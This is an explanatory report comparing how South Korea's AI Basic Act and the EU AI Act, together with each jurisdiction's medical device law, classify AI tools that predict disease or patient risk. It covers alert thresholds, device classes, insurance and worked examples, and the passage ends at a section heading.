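# How Korea and the European Union Classify Medical Prediction Tools: High-Impact AI and High-Risk AI Compared

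## Medical prediction tools and the two laws that classify them

A medical prediction tool is software that uses AI to detect a disease or to estimate a person's risk of a future health event. Examples include programs that mark suspicious shadows on chest X-rays and programs that estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital within a month. South Korea's AI Basic Act and the European Union's AI Act are general AI laws that can cover such software. The Korean law puts stricter duties on "high-impact AI", and the EU law puts them on "high-risk AI systems". The two laws use different tests for these categories, so a tool that is high-impact in Korea is not necessarily high-risk in the EU, or vice versa.

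### How a tool turns data into an alert

Imaging tools use scans, while monitoring tools use vital signs such as pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level, often collected around the clock. Others use records of diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results, past admissions and sometimes insurance claims. Developers train the model on data from past patients whose outcomes they know, adjusting it until its outputs fit those outcomes. The software then runs the same calculation on a new patient's data.

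The output may be a flag (suspicious or not), a score, or a probability. A probability is the most informative because anyone can check it against events. If a tool gives 8% to a large group of patients, about 8 in every 100 of them should go on to have the event. Clinicians often see only a flag, even when the model has computed a score or probability. In those cases, the software raises an alert for every patient whose result reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen.

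That choice determines which mistakes the tool makes. Suppose a hospital runs an early-warning tool on 1,000 ward patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate within a day, and the tool gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The figures below are invented, but the same trade-off applies to any imperfect tool.

| Alert threshold | Alerts | Deteriorating patients caught | Missed cases | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
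|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44 | 25 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 60 | 135 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 40 | 332 | 47 | 3 | 285 | 14% |

Every row uses the same model and patients. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds seven more people in danger and adds 190 false alarms, about 27 for each extra patient found. Statisticians describe this tradeoff using sensitivity, the share of patients in danger whom the tool flags, and specificity, the share of other patients whom it does not flag. At a threshold of 60, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 90%.

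Sensitivity and specificity can both be high even when most alerts are wrong, depending on where the tool is used. If a hospital uses the same tool on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, and the threshold of 60, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the tool catches 8 patients, misses 2 and raises 99 false alarms. About 7% of its alerts are then correct. A performance figure therefore means little without the tool's intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer specifies in its labelling, instructions and advertising.

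A missed case can lead to a death, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan or biopsy. Staff who have answered dozens of false alarms may also respond more slowly to the next one. Patients have no say in the alarm threshold and usually do not know it exists. If an insurer uses a similar model, a false alarm can mean that a healthy applicant pays more or is refused cover. A tool's average accuracy can also hide that it misses far more cases in one group of patients than in another. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act last July, lists bias first among AI-specific risks, followed by unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

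### Two laws built on a list

The AI Basic Act is Korea's framework law on AI, and a presidential decree, the Enforcement Decree, fills in its details. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers results "such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions", according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. High-impact AI is an AI system that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the areas listed in the Act, which include health care services and medical devices.

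The EU AI Act also works from lists, but it has two. Article 6(1) covers products regulated by listed EU product-safety laws, including the regulations on medical devices (MDR) and laboratory diagnostic devices (IVDR). Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III.

Both laws place few or no duties on most software that uses AI and many on a listed class, but the Korean law is lighter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* points out that, unlike the EU, Korea prohibits no AI practices outright, and that it caps administrative fines at 30 million won, around $21,000. Much of the Korean statute is about promoting the industry. In the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), only Articles 33 to 35 have high-impact AI in their headings, while a full chapter covers AI technology and the growth of the AI industry.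 The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* similarly describes the Korean regime as flexible but increasingly concrete and the EU model as more prescriptive.

### Who administers them

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers Korea's AI Basic Act. A company can ask MSIT to confirm whether its system is high-impact AI. According to FPF, the ministry can also inspect premises, demand documents and order a company to stop a breach. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) approves medical devices, so the maker of a diagnostic tool may have to deal with both ministries.

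The EU spreads responsibility across more authorities. Each member state had to designate its own by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, and some systems built on them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Office's exclusive powers do not cover systems related to the products in Annex I, so a medical device falls outside them even if the same company built both the device and the model inside it. National authorities therefore supervise most of the tools that hospitals buy.

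Before a high-risk system goes on sale in the EU, it also goes through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For certain devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the device as part of this assessment.

### Companies abroad, and the names for the parties

Both laws can apply to companies abroad. According to FPF's *Comparative table* (2025), the EU Act covers companies and public bodies wherever they are based, as long as someone uses their AI system in the EU. The law firm Cooley adds that the Act also applies if only the system's outputs are used in the EU. Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A company in Boston that analyses X-rays on its own servers for hospitals in Busan and Lyon therefore has to consider both laws.

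FPF thinks the Korean wording may apply more broadly than the European, because an indirect effect on the Korean market could be enough even if nobody offers the system for sale there. FPF based this reading on the statute's text alone, before the Enforcement Decree. This possible difference in scope does not matter for a tool that Korean clinicians or patients use.

A foreign company with no address or office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives three thresholds, any one of which is sufficient:

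- total revenue above 1 trillion won in the previous year (roughly $660 million to $680 million at this year's exchange rates)
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won in the previous year
- more than one million average daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year

A foreign start-up that sells a sepsis alert to four Korean hospitals would probably fall below all three thresholds, so it would not need a representative. The rest of the Act would still apply to it.

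Korean and EU law use different terms for the parties, and the terms do not match exactly. In EU law, the provider develops or markets an AI system and the deployer uses it professionally. The provider is usually a manufacturer and the deployer a hospital. Korean law distinguishes the AI developer, a business that develops and supplies AI, from the AI-using business, which offers products or services built on AI that another company supplied. Cooley warns that this division differs from the EU's, which seems right, although FPF treats the two as roughly the same. For example, a firm that licenses another company's model and sells a triage app built on it under its own name is an AI-using business in Korea. In the EU, the firm markets an AI system, which suggests that it is a provider and has heavier duties than a deployer. Korean law also defines an affected person as someone whose life,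 safety or rights an AI product or service significantly affects, such as a patient.

### When the rules apply

The EU legislated first, but Korea's stricter duties took effect first.

| Date | Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 26 December 2024 | National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act | |
| 21 January 2025 | Government promulgates the Act | |
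| 2 February 2025 | | Definitions, prohibitions and the AI literacy duty apply |
| 22 January 2026 | Act and Enforcement Decree take effect | |
| 21 July 2026 | Remaining amendments take effect | |
| 27 July 2026 | | Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | | Transparency rules apply; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2027 | | High-risk duties apply to Annex III systems |
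| 2 August 2028 | | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

The Korean Act merged 19 earlier bills, according to the OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026), and the National Assembly amended it before it took effect. Part of the amendment took effect with the Act in January 2026. The rest required a revised Enforcement Decree, which the government approved on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) confirms that the remaining changes took effect on 21 July.

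Those changes do not change the high-impact test. The law firm Shin & Kim's summary of the draft decree, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), lists priority for AI products in public procurement, help with costs for groups that have difficulty using AI, venture funding and rules for research institutes. More amendments may follow. Members of the Assembly introduced nine further bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would extend high-impact AI to systems that assign work and manage staff, but would not add any medical systems.

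The EU change was larger. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late and some member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had proposed tying the new start date to the availability of standards. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament and the Council refused and wrote fixed dates into the law.

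The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, on 2 August 2027, so the postponement gave manufacturers twelve more months. Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026 and gained sixteen months. Accounts of the postponement often get the first of these dates wrong. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and Cooley give both dates correctly, but Cuatrecasas measures both delays from August 2026. The amending regulation may have caused the confusion, because its preamble at one point gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk duties in general. The same preamble later states that the two groups had different initial dates, and its opening paragraph gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the rules would apply.

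Tools already on sale get further relief. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a given type and model on the EU market before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they went on the market. The exemption may be short-lived for medical software, since developers often retrain their models, and retraining could count as a significant change.

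In December 2026, a company that sells the same diagnostic tool in Seoul and Paris has duties under the Korean Act if the tool is high-impact AI, although MSIT is holding back most fines for now. In Paris, the tool must already comply with medical device law, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply for another twenty months.

### Six tools to classify

Who builds a tool, who uses it and what hangs on the result can all affect the outcome under these laws. Six hypothetical tools cover much of the range:

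- A chest X-ray tool marks areas of the image that may be lung cancer and gives a probability for each, for a radiologist to review.
- A ward early-warning score combines vital signs and laboratory results to estimate whether an inpatient will deteriorate within the next day.
- An emergency department triage tool ranks arriving patients by urgency from their symptoms, age and first measurements.
- An insurer's illness prediction model estimates an applicant's chance of serious disease, which the insurer uses to set a premium or refuse cover.
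- A hospital's own readmission model, which its data team built and which it has never sold, estimates who will be back within 30 days of discharge.
- A consumer app predicts a person's risk of diabetes from a questionnaire and data from a smartwatch, with no clinician involved.

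## When a prediction tool counts as a medical device, and in which class

Both AI laws refer to medical devices in their lists, so anyone classifying one of the six tools has to know whether it is a medical device and, if so, its risk class. In both jurisdictions, this depends mostly on what the manufacturer says the tool is for, and much less on how the software works.

### What makes software a medical device in the EU

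The MDR defines medical devices by their intended medical purpose, which can be prediction or prognosis of disease as well as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. Software that only estimates a patient's future risk can therefore be a device. The intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's instructions, its advertising and its clinical evaluation, which is its own review of the evidence that the device works. A company that advertises a product as a way of catching heart disease early therefore cannot avoid the MDR by writing "for wellness only" in the instructions.

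Manufacturers find the details in the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), usually called MDCG 2019-11. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of representatives of the member states, issued the current revision in June 2025. The examples below follow the May 2025 draft. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, the revision added examples and clarifications but did not change the decision steps or the structure of the classification rules. The guidance is not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

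Under the guidance, a prediction tool is a medical device if it does more than store, send or look up data, is meant to benefit individual patients, and has a medical purpose of its own. The harm it could do matters only later, when the manufacturer works out its class. A bed-planning program could therefore fall outside the definition even if its failure on a busy night could hurt patients. A harmless app would be a device if its maker claimed that it detects disease.

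Device law therefore doesn't cover billing, staff planning and e-mail software, fitness apps, electronic records that merely replace a paper file, or software that pools data for epidemiological research. One part of a product can still be a device, such as a module in a record system that reads heart traces and flags abnormal rhythms. Similarly, if someone adds alarms that contribute to diagnosis or treatment to an intensive care system that stores vital signs, device law applies to the alarm function. The group also gives the example of a dementia-detecting add-on for an ordinary voice recorder. The add-on is a device, even though the recorder was already on the market without a medical purpose.

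One example in the guidance, similar to the tools in hospital wards, is a risk score based on breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level that triggers care meant to reduce intensive care transfers, readmissions and length of stay. The group treats this score as a medical device. The software calculates it for each patient, and staff use it to decide on that patient's care. A manufacturer might hope to present such a score as administrative software, because hospital managers use readmissions and length of stay to measure efficiency.

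### MDR Rule 11

The MDR has four classes: I (lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III (highest risk). Annex VIII contains 22 classification rules. Rule 11 is written for software and has three branches. If more than one rule or branch fits, the strictest result applies. The Medical Device Coordination Group revised its general guidance on all 22 rules in April 2026, but *MDCG updates guidance on device classification, EMDN, and supply disruptions* (Eglovitch and Al-Faruque, 2026) reports no significant change to the rules themselves.

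The first branch covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software starts in class IIa. It rises to class IIb if a decision could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health or to surgery, and to class III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. The group reads this branch as covering nearly all software with a medical purpose, including software that calculates a person's risk of developing a disease. One of its class IIa examples is a device that analyses physiological measurements, such as arterial stiffness, to help prevent illness.

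Read literally, the branch would put much software in class III, because almost any wrong medical decision could lead to a death through some chain of events. The group narrows the branch by asking whether a decision based on wrong information is "reasonably likely" to have the harmful effect, and by offering a grid adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. The grid combines the patient's condition with how much weight the software's output carries in the decision.

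| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Neither | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images to guide treatment decisions is in class III. Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in class IIb because it diagnoses a serious condition. A phone app that analyses the user's heartbeat and reports abnormalities to a doctor is also in class IIb if the information is meant to guide the diagnosis.

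The classes in the last column are lenient. The group puts software that ranks chemotherapy options for a cancer patient in class IIa, reasoning that it only informs the clinician, although a bad ranking could keep the patient from getting the right drug. It puts software that analyses images for melanoma in class III because its purpose is to diagnose cancer. Rule 11 does not distinguish between diagnosing and informing; it refers only to information used to take decisions. A manufacturer that uses the last column therefore relies more on the guidance than on the law, and the group warns that its examples do not settle the final class of any device.

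The second branch covers software that only monitors physiological processes. Such software is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Software for continuous surveillance in anaesthesia, intensive care or emergency care is in class IIb, while software for readings taken in routine check-ups or at home is in class IIa. A tool that uses the same readings to make a forecast on which staff base treatment also falls under the first branch, where it can reach class III.

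Everything else is in class I. OpenRegulatory calls this a small residual category, and the group's examples are unusual products. One is an app that turns selected symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. The other is an app that predicts ovulation from body temperature and menstruation dates to help users conceive. If the maker offered the second app for contraception instead, Rule 15 would put it in class IIb, even if it used the same data and calculation.

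### Tools that rely on laboratory results: the IVDR

A tool falls under a different regulation, the IVDR, if all its data come from laboratory devices that test blood, tissue or other samples. If the data are mixed, the manufacturer has to judge which source matters most to the result. The ward risk score falls under the MDR even when a hospital adds laboratory values, because it depends mostly on vital signs. A score for the likelihood of Down syndrome falls under the IVDR because it depends mostly on blood markers, although it also uses an ultrasound measurement. This judgement is qualitative, so two companies with similar sepsis models could reasonably end up under different regulations.

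The IVDR has four classes of its own:

| Class | Risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Software that operates a class A laboratory analyser remotely |
| B | Moderate; also the default where no other rule fits | Home pregnancy tests |
| C | High for the individual | Software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious, measures long-term blood sugar to diagnose diabetes, or estimates the risk of Down syndrome |
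| D | High for the individual and for public health | Software that interprets tests confirming HIV infection |

A prediction tool that uses laboratory results most likely belongs in class B or C. Class D mainly covers dangerous infections and the safety of blood and transplants, and class A mainly covers laboratory equipment.

### Which EU classes need a notified body

Under the MDR, a notified body must be involved for devices in classes IIa, IIb and III. The manufacturer of a class I device normally declares compliance itself. If the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument, a notified body must also be involved, but it checks only those aspects. Under the IVDR, devices in classes B, C and D need a notified body, and class A devices need one only if they are sterile.

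Very little predictive software falls into MDR class I or IVDR class A, so most manufacturers of these tools need a notified body. This also affects how the AI Act classifies the tools, because Article 6(1) depends on whether a third party has to assess the product. A proposed revision of the MDR and IVDR could change which tools need third-party assessment.

### Korea's Digital Medical Products Act

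Korea used to regulate medical software under its Medical Devices Act, which was written mainly for hardware. Since 24 January 2025, the Digital Medical Products Act has taken precedence for digital products, and the older Act applies only where the new one has no provision. The new Act has three categories: digital medical devices, medicines combined with digital technology, and digital medical or health support devices. Prediction tools can fall into the first or third category.

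In Korea, a digital medical device is a medical device that uses digital technology, including AI, for one of the purposes in the Act. Shin & Kim's *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정* (2025) lists these purposes as diagnosing, treating or observing the course of a disease; predicting a patient's response to treatment and its outcome; and monitoring the effects and side effects of treatment. The Act also covers laboratory diagnostics, for which the EU has a separate regulation. The software may be part of a machine or run on its own on an ordinary computer.

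As worded, the Korean list is narrower than the European one. It mentions predicting the outcome of treatment, but not predicting future disease in a healthy person. The difference may be small in practice. Esser (2026), in *Summary of Revised Regulations on Classification and Designation of Digital Medical Products*, writes that MFDS treats AI models as digital medical devices when they support clinical decisions, and includes software that analyses medical data to predict disease. Software that gives risk estimates to doctors is therefore probably a device, but the status of software that gives them only to consumers is less certain.

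Korea and the EU also treat administrative software differently. In November and December 2024, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety consulted on a draft enforcement rule, *디지털의료제품법 시행규칙안*. The draft exempts some stand-alone software from approval, certification and notification if the software supports the work of licensed health professionals. The exemption covers software for keeping electronic medical records, and software for sending, storing, converting or displaying laboratory and device data other than medical images. The draft still treats this software as a medical device, and lets the ministry withdraw the exemption from software that might seriously harm patients. In the EU, such software is usually not a medical device.

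A third exemption in the draft could matter more for prediction tools. It covers software that collects, processes and analyses clinically or academically validated health information, using methods that MFDS specifies. A program that only calculates a published risk score for a doctor might qualify. A model that a company has trained on its own data seems much less likely to, because the company itself would have had to come up with the validated information.

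### Korean classes and routes to market

Korea numbers its classes from 1 to 4, with 4 subject to the strictest controls. Under the draft rule, MFDS sets the class of digital medical device software by considering:

- the medical situation or the patient's condition
- the software's effect on medical care
- the direct and indirect harm that poor performance or a malfunction could cause
- the software's functional characteristics

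MFDS must also consider the older criteria for potential harm in the rules for ordinary medical devices and, where relevant, laboratory diagnostics. The first two items in the list closely resemble the two sides of the EU grid, but the draft has no equivalent grid and leaves the details to an MFDS notice.

MFDS issued that classification notice in April 2025 and revised it in January 2026 as Notice 2026-4. According to Esser, the ministry still relies on three main factors: the product's intended medical purpose, its risk to users and patients, and its technical and operating characteristics. The revision clarified the definitions and the treatment of products that combine several functions, and it distinguished non-medical wellness technology more explicitly from medical devices.

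Chung, Shin and colleagues (2026), who compared the Act with foreign laws and interviewed three regulatory experts, write that the Act classifies individual products, whereas the older Act classified whole product categories. The draft rule, however, lets MFDS classify either individual products or groups of them. The experts also pointed to a lack of detailed evaluation criteria. They were interviewed in July 2025, before the latest revision of the notice, but the factors that Esser lists are too broad for a manufacturer to predict a product's class with much confidence.

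The class determines the route to market under the draft rule:

| Class | Route | Who handles the application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notification | An agency designated by MFDS |
| 2 | Certification | An agency designated by MFDS |
| 3 and 4 | Approval | MFDS itself |

There are two exceptions. A device needs approval if it is so new that MFDS has not assigned it a class. A class 2 device also needs approval if the manufacturer wants the authorities to handle its market application together with the assessments of new health technology and insurance coverage.

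Under the draft, applicants submit essentially the same file for certification as for approval. For stand-alone software, the file includes the intended purpose and working principle, software testing, clinical evidence, protection against cyberattacks and usability. Manufacturers can sometimes leave out material, for example if MFDS has already reviewed it. MFDS revised its approval and certification rules again on 27 July 2026, and *MFDS streamlines digital medical device approvals* (Jung, 2026) reports that the changes clarify when an applicant must provide clinical trial data.

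A manufacturer of an AI device can also submit a plan for future changes with its application. Esser explains that once MFDS has accepted the plan, the company can update the algorithm within the plan's limits without a full new approval. This is useful for prediction models, which lose accuracy as patients and hospital practice change. A change that could affect patient safety still needs further review.

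### Digital health support devices

Korea has a category between medical devices and ordinary consumer products, called digital medical and health support devices, that has no equivalent in EU device law. These products support medical care or help people maintain or improve their health, but are not medical devices. They may measure and analyse signals from the body, or record habits and give advice on diet and exercise. MFDS must also have designated the type of product. The category took effect on 24 January 2026. Notice 2026-4 lists the specific types, according to GCA Global's *Digital Medical and Health Support Devices in Korea* (2026).

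The controls are light. As Shin & Kim's *디지털의료제품법 제정·시행과 그 시사점* (2025) explains, a manufacturer may notify MFDS of its product and apply for performance certification, but neither is required. MFDS can collect products already on sale and test their safety, quality and performance. Esser lists step counting, heart rate during exercise and sleep tracking as typical functions of these products, and describes the certificate as a quality mark that could help with sales. Neither the certification nor the market checks apply to wellness apps outside the designated types.

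### One algorithm with five purposes

Suppose a company has an algorithm that reads the pulse from a wristband and scores heartbeat irregularity from 0 to 100. The company changes the stated purpose of the score but not the code. The EU results below follow the group's published examples. The Korean classes are estimates based on the general criteria, since MFDS would decide the actual class.

| Stated purpose | EU | Korea |
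|---|---|---|
| Show runners how well they have recovered from training | Not a device | Support device if it belongs to a designated type; otherwise outside the Act |
| Average the scores on a ward to plan staffing | Not a device | Not a device |
| Estimate the wearer's ten-year risk of stroke and suggest a check-up | Class IIa | Probably class 2, if MFDS regards it as a device |
| Detect an abnormal rhythm and alert a doctor, to guide diagnosis | Class IIb | Probably class 2 or 3 |
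| Diagnose a dangerous rhythm in emergency patients so that staff can treat it at once | Class III | Probably class 3 or 4 |

In the EU, the company could sell the first version without a notified body, but would need one for the last three. In Korea, the same change in wording could move the product from voluntary notification to requiring full MFDS approval.

The company must still have clinical evidence for every medical claim, and data from healthy runners would not support a claim about emergency patients. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2021-24* describes classification as a legal and technical conclusion, not a marketing choice, and says manufacturers should consider the device's actual characteristics as well as its stated purpose.

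The approach leaves a gap. A runner with chest pain might see a good recovery score and decide not to see a doctor. The algorithm could be as wrong about that runner as about an emergency patient, but in the EU no notified body would have examined it, because the company never offered it for that use. If the company later advertises the score as a way to detect heart disease, the score becomes a medical device, even if the software has not changed.

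## The Korean test: a listed area and a serious effect

A tool that MFDS regulates as a digital medical device falls in one of the areas listed in Korea's AI Basic Act. It is high-impact AI only if it could also seriously affect someone's life, bodily safety or basic rights. Before launch, the company that offers the tool has to decide whether it is high-impact, and can ask MSIT if unsure.

### What Article 2(4) covers

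Article 2(4) of the Act sets two conditions for high-impact AI. The system must be likely to have a serious effect on, or pose a risk to, human life, bodily safety or basic rights. It must also be used in one of the listed areas.

English translations differ on the first condition. CSET's version mentions only the potential to "significantly impact" life, safety or rights. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), a law firm's account of MSIT's draft guideline, adds "or pose risks to", which is closer to the Korean. Taken literally, those words would cover almost every diagnostic tool, because any such tool can be wrong about a patient. But MSIT's guideline requires the risk to be serious as well, so the difference matters less in practice.

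The Act names ten areas, four of which matter for medical software, and lets the government add more by decree. The letters follow CSET's translation, and the examples are illustrative.

| Item | Area | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Setting up and running a system for providing and using health care | Software that matches donor organs to patients across a country |
| (d) | Developing and using medical devices and digital medical devices | Software that controls an insulin pump |
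| (g) | Judgments or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments | Software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs |
| (i) | Decisions by government and public institutions that affect the public, such as checking eligibility or collecting charges | Software that a city uses to decide who qualifies for home care |

The other six are energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, transport, and the assessment of school pupils. In August, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo still counted ten areas in the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), so the government does not seem to have added any.

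The area depends on what a company uses the AI for, not on the company's industry. Lee gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, which puts that AI in the hiring area. AI that a hospital uses to screen applicants is in the hiring area too. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out in *South Korea's AI Basic Act: Seeking Balance Between Industry Innovation and Social Risk* (2026) that the Act applies equally to small firms without compliance staff.

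### Health care and medical devices

Item (d) is the easier of the two health areas to apply because it takes its definitions from device law. It covers any tool that is a medical device under the Medical Devices Act or a digital medical device under the Digital Medical Products Act. The manufacturer's stated purpose therefore matters here too, since it largely determines whether a tool is a device.

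Item (d) mentions only medical devices and digital medical devices, so it does not cover digital medical and health support devices, such as sleep trackers of a type that MFDS has designated. It does cover software that the 2024 draft rule exempts from MFDS approval, because that software is still a medical device. The maker of a simple risk-score calculator could therefore have to review the program under the AI Basic Act even if no application to MFDS is required.

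The word "development" may extend the item further. If a manufacturer uses AI to design a heart valve that contains no software, the AI appears to be in the listed area because it helps to develop a medical device, even though it never processes a patient's data.

Item (c) is harder to interpret. It refers to the Framework Act on Health and Medical Services, which defines health care as everything that the state, health institutions and health professionals do to protect and improve people's health. But item (c) covers setting up and running a "system" for providing and using that care. This could mean only the organisation of care across many institutions, such as emergency referrals or organ allocation. Lee's summary shortens the item to the provision of health care, which suggests a broader reading that includes software used in a single hospital.

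The choice between these readings matters most for tools that are not medical devices, because item (d) already covers medical devices. If a company words its instructions carefully enough to stay outside device law, its product might still fall under item (c). It is safer for a company to assume the broader reading. This adds little burden, since a tool that can't seriously harm anyone won't meet the other condition.

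### Decisions on individual rights, and the insurance question

Item (g) can cover health predictions that never reach a doctor or hospital. Its only named examples are hiring and loan assessments, and the Act does not mention insurance. Lawyers have not settled whether an insurer's model falls under item (g).

Lee thinks that insurance underwriting, the decision whether to accept an applicant, could be covered, along with staff appraisals and promotions. The Korean text follows its two examples with *deung* (등), meaning roughly "and the like", so the list is open. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, was more cautious at a public seminar in Seoul on 16 November. Kang considered it unclear whether the area extends from loans to insurance pricing or automated investment, but agreed that both can greatly affect people. Kang asked for the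 law to specify which tasks it covers, so that companies can predict whether a service is high-impact, but did not ask for all such services to count.

The argument for including insurance is stronger when the insurer refuses cover than when it sets a price. A refusal closely resembles a rejected loan application, because in both cases a company scores a person's risk and then declines to sign a contract. The Act names jobs and loans even though nobody has a right to a particular job or loan, so the lack of a right to an insurance policy is a weak reason to exclude insurance.

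Pricing is less clear. A premium is an obligation, so a model that doubles someone's premium probably has a significant effect on their obligations. A model that adds 3% may not, and the Act sets no threshold for significance. An insurer could also argue that the National Assembly left insurance off the Korean list on purpose. The EU AI Act, which lists life and health insurance, was already in force when the Assembly passed the Korean Act in December 2024. It is just as possible that the Assembly did not mean to exclude insurance, because an open list does not have to name every area it covers.

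Besides falling in a listed area, the model would have to be likely to seriously affect basic rights. A model that predicts illness uses sensitive health data and can shut out the people who most need cover, so it can affect both privacy and equal treatment. This makes the condition fairly easy to meet when the model is used to refuse cover. An insurer that builds its own model could also argue that it sells insurance and does not "provide" AI to anyone.

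Public insurance is a clearer case. If a public institution used a model to decide who is eligible or what to charge, item (i) would apply, because its examples include eligibility checks and the collection of charges.

### How serious the effect must be

The Enforcement Decree sets out the factors MSIT considers when it classifies a system. A law firm's summary of the September 2025 draft, published by the legal directory Chambers, lists the area of use; the extent, severity and frequency of risks to basic rights; and the particular features of the field. The Stimson Center listed much the same factors in July, six months after the final decree took effect, and criticised them for leaving the definition unclear.

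MSIT's guideline on determining high-impact AI gives companies more help. The ministry released a draft in September 2025 and finalised it in January 2026 with four other guidelines. Another newsletter on the Chambers site reports that the transparency guideline changed most between the drafts and the final versions. In Lee's account, the final determination guideline keeps the draft's two-step structure. A company first checks whether its AI falls in a listed area and, if it does, assesses how serious the effect could be. The AI is high-impact only if it meets both conditions.

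According to Lee, the assessment of seriousness takes in:

- how far the risk extends and how grave it is
- how often harm could occur
- what happens if the AI malfunctions
- how far a person genuinely intervenes

According to Bae, Kim & Lee's commentary on the draft, a company looks at the AI's intended purpose, functions and context of use, then makes an overall judgment about how essential the affected rights and interests are and how much the AI increases the risk to them. For example, wrong cancer diagnoses and wrong parking bills could be equally frequent, but a patient's survival is far more essential than the few thousand won a driver might lose.

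The commentary does not specify a baseline for judging the increase in risk. The natural one is the same care without the AI. If nurses miss 12 deteriorating patients in 1,000 without a tool and 10 with it, the tool has lowered the overall risk. It may still have created a new risk for a particular group of patients, if nurses used to catch their symptoms and the model does not detect them.

The draft guideline encourages companies to measure risk, but not to rely on the measurements alone. They may also consider the AI's benefits and whether society accepts it. This is reasonable up to a point, since saving many lives should count to some extent in the classification. But a benefit to most patients doesn't make an error less serious for the patient it harms. A company that gives heavy weight to benefits could argue against almost any high-impact classification, because makers of medical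 software nearly always expect it to help.

The ward early-warning tool shows how the decree's factors can conflict. Lowering its alert threshold makes missed cases less frequent but no less severe, because any missed patient could die. It also produces many more false alarms, each much less serious than a death. The factors include no formula for combining these effects, so two careful companies could assess the same tool and disagree.

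"Features of the field" is the vaguest of the decree's factors, and in medicine it could count in either direction. Patients are often ill, frightened and unable to check what the software has done, which makes errors more dangerous. But medicine already has licensed professionals and device approval, which may catch some errors before they reach a patient.

Lee illustrates the dividing line with hiring. Software that corrects spelling in a CV only assists, while software that scores and ranks applicants effectively determines who fails. The table below applies the same reasoning to health care. Its classifications are estimates based on the factors above, not MSIT rulings.

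| Use of AI | Listed area | What an error could do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting and delivering insulin doses through a pump | Medical devices | Kill the patient within hours | High-impact |
| Choosing which patient receives a donor organ | Health care system | Leave a patient without a transplant | High-impact |
| Grading mild acne to help choose a cream | Medical devices, if sold for treatment | Cause irritation or a few weeks' delay | Probably not high-impact |
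| Sending appointment reminders | Health care system, on the broad reading | Cause a missed visit, which staff can usually rebook | Not high-impact |
| Correcting spelling in clinic letters | Health care system, on the broad reading | Usually nothing, but a changed drug name could be dangerous | Probably not high-impact |

The last row shows why a company should consider the harm its software could cause, not only how modest the software sounds. A spelling tool that can replace one drug name with another might seriously harm a patient. If the developer prevents the tool from editing drug names and doses, there is a much better reason to treat it as ordinary software.

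The guideline does not bind the courts. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Andrew Eichen, a lawyer at ZwillGen, describes the ministry's guidance as interpretive and likely to change. A company that follows it closely has good evidence that it took care, but a judge could still classify its tool differently.

### Device class does not decide the matter

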